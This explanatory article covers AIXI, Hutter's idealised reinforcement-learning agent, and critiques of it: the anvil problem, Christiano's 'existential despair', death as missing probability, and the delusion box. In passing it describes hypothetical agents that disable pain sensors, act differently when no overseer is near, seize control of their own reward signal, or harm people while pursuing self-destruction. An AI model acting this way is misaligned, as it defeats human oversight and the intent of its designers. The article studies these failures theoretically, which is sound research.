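# AIXI's philosophical defects and whether they can be repaired

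## What is AIXI, and why is it called an ideal agent?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an intelligent agent, one that acts, observes what follows, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, gives the best course of action for an agent that knows the odds of everything that may happen to it. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction predicts data from an unknown source, assuming only that a computer program could have produced them. Hutter replaced the known odds in decision theory with Solomonoff's predictor. The resulting agent needs no advance knowledge of its surroundings, but no computer can run it exactly.

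In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but conceded that it was difficult to prove this rigorously or even to say precisely in what sense it was true. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gave a gentler exposition, and the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gave the full proofs. A review of the book, *Universal artificial intelligence* (2005), considered the question settled for mathematicians but not for pragmatists.

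That verdict still holds up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that is mostly at Google DeepMind and includes Hutter, treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. It also compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't by itself show anyone how to build an engine.

### Actions, percepts and environments

At each time step $t$, the agent emits an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and outgoing network packets, whose observations are camera and sensor data, and whose rewards might come from a human supervisor. Rewards can be very sparse. For example, a chess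 player might get 1 for winning a game and 0 at all other times. The theory assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, and bounded rewards.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept from the history and the latest action. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, so that situations recur and the agent can learn from repetition. AIXI does not make this assumption, so its environments may depend on the whole past, never show the same situation twice, and contain traps the agent cannot escape.

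Hutter writes $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$. The environment must be chronological, which means that a percept may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones. The double bar marks something easy to overlook. Actions stand to the right of it as free inputs, in the way that a function takes an argument, and the environment assigns them no probability at all. As Leike stresses, an environment is therefore not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. To get the probability of a complete history one has to add a policy $\pi$ and multiply the two step by step:

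$$\nu^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid \text{history before } k)\;\nu(e_k \mid \text{history before } k,\ a_k).$$

Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Leike calls this the dualistic model because the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing the player. The model is accurate for a chess program but not for a robot whose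 processor sits in the same room as everything else.

### The universal prior

If the agent knew the true environment, usually written $\mu$, it would only have to plan, by calculating the expected reward of every policy and following the best one. Hutter calls this informed agent AI$\mu$ and says it is unremarkable. But $\mu$ is unknown, so a Bayesian (someone who handles uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the candidates and updating them on evidence) replaces it with a weighted mixture of possible environments. The Bayesian approach doesn't specify which environments to include or how to weight them, but Solomonoff's theory specifies both.

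Take a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run the program of any other, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its program. A particular program of 3 bits comes up with probability 1/8, one of 5 bits with probability 1/32, and one of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The probability that the output begins with a given string $x$ is then the sum over all programs that produce such an output:

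$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

This is Solomonoff's universal prior. Short programs contribute most, in keeping with Ockham's razor, and every program that fits the data contributes something, following Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations that agree with the evidence. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program for it. Up to a constant factor, the same prior is a mixture in which each hypothesis $\nu$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

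The hypotheses in that mixture are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the report's later arguments depend on both properties. A semimeasure assigns probabilities that may add up to less than one. This happens because a program can print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of all continuations of a string add up to less than the probability of the string. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below. To approximate $M(x)$, one can run all programs side by side, a little longer each round, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever some program $p$ has printed $x$. The running total only rises, and it tends to $M(x)$. But nobody can tell at any stage how much is still missing, since a program that has printed nothing so far may still print $x$.

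Limit-computability is a weaker notion. A program may revise its answer finitely many times, up or down, without ever indicating which answer is final. The probability of the next symbol under Solomonoff's prior is limit-computable in this sense, to any given precision. It is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates both rise towards their limits, so the estimate of the ratio can fall as well as rise.

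For an agent the construction needs one change. The programs now read the agent's actions and print percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The coin flips generate only the program $q$, and the actions are supplied as input, so they don't lower the probability. Hutter gave the name AI$\xi$, or AIXI, to the agent that plans with $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) instead of $\mu$. Its hypothesis class, the set of environments it gives nonzero probability, contains every environment that a program can simulate. It also contains random environments, because each one amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

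### The rule for choosing an action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line. At step $t$ AIXI takes the action

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\ \max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\ \big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $m$ is the last step of the agent's life, $q$ ranges over programs for environments, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $U$ is the universal machine that runs them. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. Any program that contradicts what happened before step $t$ is eliminated, and this is the only way AIXI learns. The square bracket contains the total reward from step $t$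 to step $m$. Each $\sum$ averages over what the agent might perceive, each $\max$ picks the best action at that point, and $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest resulting value.

Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent will see $e_t$ before it has to choose $a_{t+1}$. The weights are not probabilities until they are divided by the total weight of the surviving programs, but this divisor is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change the choice. After acting, the agent receives the real percept and repeats the calculation with a history that is one step longer.

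The designer still has to choose the lifetime $m$ and the machine $U$. Many later papers replace $m$ with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. $U$ determines how long each program is. Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, but the choice of $U$ has turned out to matter more than he then supposed.

In a toy example of the rule, an agent has two levers and two pulls, and only two environments are possible. In the left-paying world, which takes 3 bits to describe, the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever always pays 0. In the right-paying world, which takes 5 bits, the payoffs are reversed. The raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when divided by their sum, 5/32. Either first pull shows the agent which world it is in, so the second pull is certain to earn 1.

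| First pull | World | Weight | First reward | Best second pull | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left-paying | 0.8 | 1 | Left | 2 |
| Left | Right-paying | 0.2 | 0 | Right | 1 |
| Right | Left-paying | 0.8 | 0 | Left | 1 |
| Right | Right-paying | 0.2 | 1 | Right | 2 |

Starting left is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and starting right is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so AIXI pulls left. An agent that had to choose both pulls in advance could do no better than left twice, which is worth 1.6. AIXI gains the other 0.2 by reacting to the first result, and the alternation of $\max$ and $\sum$ takes this gain into account automatically. For this reason AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it explores exactly when it expects the information to increase later reward enough to make up for any reward it gives up by exploring.

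### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter's best guarantee about learning is on-policy, meaning that it is about histories that the agent's own policy produces. An off-policy result is about actions that the policy would not choose.

In Solomonoff's original setting, which has no actions, the error on each bit is the squared difference between its predicted and true probabilities. If the true source $\mu$ is computable, the expected errors over an endless sequence add up to less than about $0.35 \cdot K(\mu)$, give or take a constant. For a source whose shortest description is 1,000 bits, the total is at most roughly 350, so the errors must shrink toward zero. Hutter extended this result to AIXI with a proof in which the actions are, in his phrase, "pure spectators". If the true environment is computable, then with probability 1 the probabilities that $\xi$ gives for the next percept converge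 to the true ones along the history that the agent lives through.

AIXI is by definition optimal under its own prior, which weights environments by their simplicity. No agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all environments in the class using those weights. Hutter and Shane Legg later proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the top score by construction. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is optimal in precisely this average sense, and that it does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment.

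Changing the levers' rewards shows how much these two things can differ. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 in both worlds, while the right lever gives 0 in a world of 3 bits and 2 in a world of 10 bits. The odds are now 128 to 1 in favour of the simpler world. Trying the right lever once loses 1 if the simpler world is real and gains 1 for every remaining step if it is not, so the trial is worth making only with more than 128 steps to go. With fewer, AIXI pulls left to the end. Every prediction it makes about the lever it pulls comes true, but if the 10-bit world is the real one, it gets half the reward it could have had. Hutter noted in 2003 that AIXI's choices approach those of the informed agent only if its predictions also converge for the actions it does not take, and that in some relevant environments they do not.

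Some of the shortfall arises because acting in an unknown environment is much harder than predicting one, and it would be unfair to hold this against AIXI in particular. In an example that Hutter calls HeavenHell, the first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a reward of 0 forever, and the two possible environments differ in which action does which. The informed agent knows which environment it is in and always gets the reward of 1. Any agent without that information, however clever, gets 0 forever in one of the two environments. In another example, only one of a large set of possible actions gives a reward. If identifying that action takes 20 bits, an agent may need about a million failed attempts to find it, whereas Hutter's bound for predicting a deterministic sequence of the same complexity allows fewer than 28 mistakes.

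Other results count against AIXI more directly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter about agents that never randomise, of which AIXI is one. With values scaled so that the best conceivable is 1, for any margin smaller than 1/4, no such agent can guarantee that in every environment of the class its value will eventually stay within that margin of the best achievable. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike later showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments.

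The word "ideal" needs some care. Hutter defended it in 2012 on the grounds that AIXI can interact with any computable environment, that its definition has no gaps or contradictions, and that it is optimal in the senses established by then. The same article describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, "since it is only limit-computable". This slightly overstated AIXI's computability. Leike proved that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, although versions whose value is arbitrarily close to AIXI's are. AIXI is ideal in roughly the way that a frictionless plane is, since it shows what would follow if limits on computation were removed. It is then fair to ask whether removing them also removes the other difficulties of acting intelligently.

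Critics have disputed that AIXI is an ideal agent. Some object that it cannot represent itself as a part of the world, its own choices as events with causes, or another agent as powerful as itself. Others object to what it would do, for instance when it could seize control of its reward, when something other than its own policy has determined its action, or when it starts from an unlucky prior. AIXI is also incomputable, which raises the question of how much of it is left in a program that can run.

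## Can AIXI understand that it is part of the world?

If a robot runs AIXI, or a program close to it, its processor is part of the world it is learning about. Critics argue that AIXI could never understand this about itself, for two independent reasons that writers often conflate. First, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so none of those environments contains AIXI. Second, the definition of AIXI places its policy outside the environment, so none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that the world can alter that policy.

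### Too hard to compute, and fixed from outside

Every environment in the class is lower semicomputable. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than that, because they depend on comparing expected rewards under a mixture of all these environments. Suppose a room contains a second AIXI whose moves the first can watch. A program that simulated the room would have to compute what an AIXI does, which no program can do, so the room is not in the class. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a lone AIXI's history has the same problem, because it includes the agent's own actions and the process that produces them is outside the class.

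AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, has the same problem. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Rob Bensinger notes in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender called Xia, that AIXItl is itself far too big to be one of those programs. Its running time is roughly $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$ when $l$ is 1,000.

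The absence of the true world from AIXI's hypothesis class harms its predictions less than one might expect. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Solomonoff's mixture as a crowd of experts, each of which starts with a certain amount of trust. If an expert has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture's total loss can exceed that expert's by at most 100 bits, where loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This bound holds whether or not the true world is in the class, so AIXI would predict a second AIXI about as well as any program could. But its beliefs might oscillate forever, and it might be wrong about hidden causes even while it predicted well. The known guarantees about its actions also assume that the true environment is in the class. The class can be enlarged using reflective oracles, which answer questions about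 programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

Enlarging the class does not remove the other obstacle, which is that AIXI's formula takes a $\max$ over actions at every future step. A program for an environment can determine what the agent will see, but the formula assumes that the agent will respond with the best available action, so nothing that happens in the modeled environment can change the agent's policy.

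A very simple agent that any laptop could run can have this defect in full. Suppose the agent has two moves, and on each it can pull one of two levers, which give rewards of 1 and 0. On its first move, it can instead hit its own computer with a hammer for an immediate reward of 1.5, but the damaged computer will then pull the lever that gives 0. Pulling the good lever twice yields 2 in total, and using the hammer yields 1.5. But if the agent's only hypothesis is that the levers will keep giving the same rewards, the formula gives the hammer a value of 1.5 + max(1, 0) = 2.5, because it counts the better lever's reward for the second move. The agent therefore uses the hammer.

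Suppose the agent also has a hypothesis on which neither lever gives any reward after a blow. Under this hypothesis, the hammer is worth only 1.5. AIXI's class already contains many ordinary computable environments like this one. AIXI can therefore represent that damage to a certain box will reduce its reward, but not that the damage does so by changing what AIXI chooses. The anvil argument depends on how much it matters that AIXI cannot represent this.

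### The anvil argument

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI was the wrong ideal to build towards, chiefly because it relies on Solomonoff induction, and Bensinger developed the case. Suppose that engineers build a physical approximation of AIXI and let it run its own experiments. It has never experienced its own destruction. Each of its hypotheses is a program that sends it percepts and waits for its next action, and the simplest of these programs predict that percepts will continue much as before, whatever happens to the physical machine. The agent may therefore drop an anvil on the machine to learn what happens, or to reach a reward it suspects is there.

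Xia first suggests letting the agent examine its own hardware. A scanner could report the state of each of the agent's transistors as a 0 or a 1, until the agent knew its hardware in detail. Bensinger grants that the agent would predict the scanner's output very well. But it would still assume that its future actions will come from correctly updating on its present memories, because that assumption is in the equation and no scanner reading can be evidence against it.

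The critic in the dialogue admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would expect to see after the blow. An agent that has always lived in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory, while one that had noticed dirt on its camera lens might expect a better view with the camera gone. The argument therefore shows only that AIXI lacks one particular reason to spare its computer. What it would do depends on which other reasons its experience has supplied. Bensinger also claims that AIXI cannot conceive of death at all. That claim is too strong if Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) are right, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, to interpret a semimeasure's missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die.

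People usually learn about mortal danger by seeing what happens to others and taking themselves to be the same sort of thing. Bensinger says that AIXI cannot make this inference because none of its hypotheses treat it as one mind among many. A reader of the dialogue proposed testing this by putting several robots, each running a copy of AIXItl, in a room with mirrors and letting each one read the others' streams of observations and rewards. After some years, the shortest program that accounts for all the streams might be one that computes every robot by the same rule. If an anvil then fell on one robot and its stream turned to garbage, the others would have evidence that anvils turn streams to garbage. Another reader objected that a neighbour's destruction is only one more input for the survivors, whose own streams continue.

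The objection seems right about what the survivors have observed, but it seems to dismiss too quickly what they could infer from it. A general rule that covers all the streams and predicts garbage for crushed robots is a good hypothesis about future percepts. A rival rule makes the same prediction for every robot except the one whose stream the agent receives. Which rule is shorter depends on the details, and nobody has proved that AIXItl would favour the general one.

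Demski and Garrabrant make a broader case, in which self-destruction is only one of several problems. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who plays real life. Emmy's world is larger than she is, so she can't store even one complete and accurate model of it. It has no fixed channels through which all influence must pass, and it can contain copies of her. Because she is made of the same material as everything else, she can improve herself and can also break. They say AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but that there is no comparably good theory of agents like Emmy.

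Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rational behaviour only by making the agent much bigger than its world. They don't mind that it is an idealisation that can't be run, and compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist who is happy with an intractable model so long as it explains something about tractable ones. Approximating AIXI more closely would give a better Alexei, but some of Emmy's problems are of a different kind, such as deciding whether to add memory to her own processor. Bensinger observes that an AIXI-like agent could learn which upgrades its trainers reward without ever understanding that an upgrade would improve its later decisions.

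### Human dualists and the work that pain does

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He argues that people believed in a soul separate from the body through most of history and mostly got along fine. Their false theory of where their thoughts took place evidently did not stop them from avoiding physical danger.

The comparison is partly fair, but human dualists had two advantages over AIXI. First, they could change their minds. If a surgeon's electrode alters what a patient decides to do, the patient can conclude that the brain makes decisions, but AIXI has no corresponding hypothesis to adopt. Second, human dualists felt pain and feared it long before they had any opinion about souls.

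The obvious repair is to give the agent something like pain. Its designers could lower the reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil, or wire sensors in its body to do so. AIXI can learn what precedes this signal without knowing what the signal means. Xia adds that Solomonoff inductors are best at generalising, so an agent that has met eight dangers, each of which hurt more as it came closer, should predict the ninth well.

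Bensinger first replies that some dangers give no warning. An agent that only has to stay away from cliffs can learn to do so from graded punishments, but one that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal and no milder mistake comes first. Some tampering with memory would also erase the record of the punishment for it. And if people hand out the punishments, the agent learns what its trainers consider dangerous, so it will not fear a hazard that they overlook. It may even notice that punishment comes only when someone is near the button, and try the cliff again when nobody is there. A sensor built into the agent's body would avoid this last problem, but the agent might learn to disable it.

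Small punishments can also fail because AIXI weighs them against everything it might gain. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.5 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that jumping off a cliff will raise its reward to 1 per step. Otherwise, it expects its reward to stay the same. Jumping then has an expected gain of 0.01 × 500 = 5, so pain that reduces its total reward by 3 won't prevent it. To deter the agent no matter how probable it considers the higher reward, the expected loss would have to be about 500. Bensinger likewise concludes that the punishment must be on the scale of all the reward the agent could still collect. But Hutter's model bounds the reward at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can only lose 500 by receiving nothing for the remaining 1,000 steps. It would therefore have to expect roughly what destruction brings,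 which mild punishments can't let it experience.

People born unable to feel pain provide some evidence of how much pain contributes. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on two siblings who also could not sweat, describes many of these patients' wounds as largely self-inflicted out of curiosity, which closely resembles the anvil problem. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that accumulated bites, burns and fractures help shorten such children's lives. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) cites earlier estimates that nearly 20% of patients with the form that prevents sweating die before the age of three. That figure overstates the effect of missing pain, because overheating can also kill these children.

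Early diagnosis and close supervision have since improved their prospects a good deal. One girl, described in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, bit her fingers at six months without distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot. Because she showed no pain, doctors at first took it for an infection and X-rayed it only weeks later. By five she had stopped biting her fingers, after people had taught her and reasoned with her. The 37-year-old woman in *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* had burns and minor fractures as a child but little other medical history.

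Young children do not seem to stay safe because they have a correct theory of their place in nature, since children who lack only the pain signal hurt themselves badly. This supports Hutter's view that dualism is not the decisive fault. A parent who commented on Bensinger's dialogue similarly said that only constant watching had kept the children from this kind of mistake. But the five-year-old girl also learned from explanations, and explanations of danger work largely by telling a child that her body is like other people's. AIXI could learn that such warnings predict a loss of reward, but only as a regularity about one particular box, with no general reason to expect that crushing it would be worse than crushing any other. Reversible tampering might supply the missing evidence. Hardened AIXI, which recomputes its past choices and attributes any discrepancy to the environment, uses this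 approach.

### Would AIXI decide that its actions do nothing?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought self-destruction was among the milder possibilities. His *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) describes a danger that is almost the reverse of the anvil problem. The agent learns physics so well that it finds its own computer in the world, concludes that its choices don't affect the computer's output, and starts to behave erratically.

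Christiano imagines the agent in an indestructible box, with one wire bringing percepts in and another carrying actions out. The universe outside has simple laws that the agent can discover. Two models fit everything the agent has seen. In the control model, the agent's chosen actions determine the signal on the outgoing wire, and physics runs as usual everywhere else. The physics-only model applies the laws of physics everywhere and ignores the actions supplied to it. It still predicts the right signal on the wire because the agent's computer is a physical object. The control model has to specify which part of the universe the actions take over. Christiano allows 10,000 bits for this, so the physics-only model starts with about $2^{10000}$ times the weight.

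That alone would be harmless. A model in which actions have no effect adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the agent's choice depends on the other models. But some of those also outweigh the control model. Christiano describes a deliberately silly one, in which physics ignores the agent unless it outputs a certain string of 19 bits, which earns it a large reward. If this password model takes 100 bits more than physics alone, it still outweighs the control model by a factor of $2^{9900}$, so the agent will want to try the password. When that fails, there are countless others to try, along with stranger models that nobody would think to write down.

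Wyeth replied in a comment on the essay that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so the actions add nothing to a program's length. If the agent sees its arm move just as it chose, the shortest program that explains this copies the choice from the input. Wyeth also expected the models in which actions don't matter to cancel out.

The first point needs care because Christiano's count already treats the actions as free input. The 10,000 bits specify where the actions enter the physical world. If a physics-only program can derive the agent's outputs from physics, it needs no more bits and keeps its 10,000-bit advantage over the control model. If it cannot, it must encode every output that affects later percepts. Each unpredictable yes-or-no choice adds one bit, so the advantage is gone after about 10,000 such choices.

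For exact AIXI this favours Wyeth, at least as long as its choices remain hard to predict. No program computes AIXI, so no program in the class can contain a working AIXI and read off its outputs. The very limitation that prevents AIXI from representing itself also protects it from despair. (An AIXI that did the same thing every day would be less safe, since a short program could predict it without simulating it.)

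A physical approximation of AIXI has no such protection in principle, and Christiano was mainly concerned with approximations. He considered whether they might still be protected because the agent can't simulate the machine it is running on, so it can check the control model at almost every step but the physics-only model at only a few. He thought it unwise to rely on this, because a sensible reasoner should give some fixed probability to the claim that physics determines all the outputs, including those it has not checked. People likewise believe that brains obey physics without simulating one. An agent that could watch its own circuits would have even more reason to believe that physics determines its outputs.

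One reader suggested that each password model has a twin that subtracts the same reward, so that the two cancel. The universal prior doesn't guarantee that the twins have equal weight, and Christiano considered complete cancellation wildly unlikely. But Wyeth reported that an approximation of one version of AIXI seemed to work acceptably, even though that version predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, so its actions are no longer free and despair should be most likely. The outcome depends on how the approximation searches for models, so neither a few successful runs nor Christiano's argument can establish how approximations in general will behave.

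### An agent made of the world's own bits

If the trouble comes from placing the agent outside the world, one remedy is to remove the boundary between them. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does this in two stages. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes a program for its next self, $\pi'_{t+1}$, and the environment returns the program it will actually have, $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be quite different. An outside computer of unlimited power still runs the program. The second stage removes that computer, so the environment does the agent's computing as well. The agent is now a pattern of bits on one of the tapes of the machine that computes the world, and the machine reads and writes those bits like any others.

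Actions and percepts disappear from the mathematics. What remains is a sequence of states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ of the part of the world that counts as the agent, and a distribution $\rho$ that gives the probability of each state after the earlier ones. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

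Here $\pi_{<t}$ stands for the states before step $t$, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount. $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, the longest the programmers are prepared to write. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. This formula has a single $\max$, taken before the agent's life begins, whereas AIXI's has one at every step. The rest of the formula sums over what the world does afterwards, including what it does to the agent, so it drops the assumption that no event can overwrite the policy.

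Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may need to detect and dodge gliders or drift away from where it began. A square that destroyed its own heart as an experiment would score badly, even though the definition includes no pain signal or special symbol for death.

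This definition is so general that we can learn very little from it about how such a square would think. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the best program may or may not reason about itself, to whatever extent suits its world. They also admit to knowing far too little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is of much use. AIXI's definition at least yields theorems about what the agent will learn.

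Demski and Garrabrant object that someone still has to evaluate the $\arg\max$. The definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and picks the agent to put into it. Orseau and Ring themselves say that only whatever sets the initial program makes a genuine choice. They add that real programmers are part of the world too, but the designer in the equation is outside it. That designer writes $\tilde l$ bits and then watches what happens, much like an AIXI that acts only once. The dualism now separates the designer, rather than the agent, from the world, and a program inside the world that had to build its own successor would face Emmy's problem again.

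## What does AIXI make of its own death and of control over its reward?

Some programs in AIXI's hypothesis class stop printing percepts at some point. When that happens, the agent receives no percept after its latest action and cannot act again, because a policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept. Martin and colleagues define this as death, so AIXI can represent its own death.

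### Death as missing probability

Write $h$ for the history before step $t$. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in an environment $\nu$, its probability of dying at that step is whatever probability $\nu$ fails to give to any percept:

$$L_\nu(h\,a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h\,a_t).$$

If an environment assigns probability 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest, the agent dies with the remaining probability of 0.1. AIXI estimates its probability of death as the amount by which the percept probabilities under its mixture $\xi$ fall short of 1.

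Hutter included these programs because nobody can filter them out, not to represent death. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs will go on printing and which will stop. Even so, the missing probability behaves much like a more familiar model of death, a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues add a death percept with a reward of 0, which appears with exactly the missing probability and then repeats forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one, because the two sums of expected reward differ only by terms multiplied by 0.

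AIXI treats death as an endless run of zero reward, although its designers didn't choose that value. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it lives and has ten steps left. Living gives a total reward of 5 and dying immediately gives 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living gives a total of −5 and dying immediately still gives 0, so the agent seeks death.

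| Rewards | Live for ten steps | Die now |
|---|---|---|
| As first given | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered by 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Lowered by 1, with death also lowered to −1 a step | −5 | −10 |

The same change does not affect the preferences of an agent that cannot die. If one way of living gives a reward of 0.5 a step and another gives 0.3, their totals go from 5 and 3 to −5 and −7, and the first is still better by 2. The obvious repair is to model death explicitly and give it a reward that shifts with the others, as in the last row of the table.

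Martin and colleagues prove that AI$\mu$, the agent that knows its environment, never takes an action certain to kill it if rewards are non-negative, and always takes one when it can if they are negative. They suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, perhaps before it had improved itself to a dangerous level. Nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition for shutting it down. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Its rewards would give it no reason to avoid harming people who stood in the way of its reliably destroying itself.

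### What the agent learns by surviving

AIXI has trouble learning how dangerous its environment is. Suppose a world $\mu$ kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step, and a safe twin of $\mu$ instead distributes that 0.1 among the possible percepts in proportion to their probabilities. Each step the agent survives lowers the odds of $\mu$ against its twin by a tenth, so after 50 steps they have fallen by a factor of almost 200. Only the agent's death could raise these odds, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

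Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise on any history. They also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 as it continues to survive, however risky the environment is. The result about odds is more informative here, because an agent that faces a constant 10% risk of death at each step will almost certainly die long before the limit matters.

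Someone who has survived 50 rounds of apparent Russian roulette should suspect that the gun isn't loaded, and AIXI's confidence that it is safe is likewise justified when averaged over its prior. But in a world that really is dangerous, the agent gets bolder the luckier it has been.

AIXI may not learn about the risks it avoids. Suppose one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff to certain death. If AIXI never jumps, it observes nothing that distinguishes this world from one where the jump is harmless, so it keeps the probability it initially assigned to the jump being deadly. It can become certain that it will survive on its present course without concluding that it is immortal. None of these theorems guarantees that the initial probability is high enough to deter it from jumping, so they do not resolve the anvil problem.

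### The delusion box

Critics also complain that AIXI values a signal rather than the state of the world it is supposed to indicate. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine this with an imaginary "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box applies to the world's output. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to deliver any percept the agent chooses.

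An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects to earn honestly if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore start to use the box no later than when

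$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A probability of two thirds is enough if honest work yields a reward of 0.5, but the agent may need to be about 91% sure if the reward is 0.9.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others that differ from it only in what they value and how far ahead they look. The first has a goal defined by its observations, such as seeing a certain sequence, and it uses the box to show itself that sequence. The second values correct predictions, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict. Both have to give up their real observations of the world to do this, whereas the reward-maximiser replaces only its reward and can keep its other percepts. The third values knowledge and will not use the box consistently, because the box can only show it what it has put in. Ring and Orseau argue for most of this informally rather than proving it.

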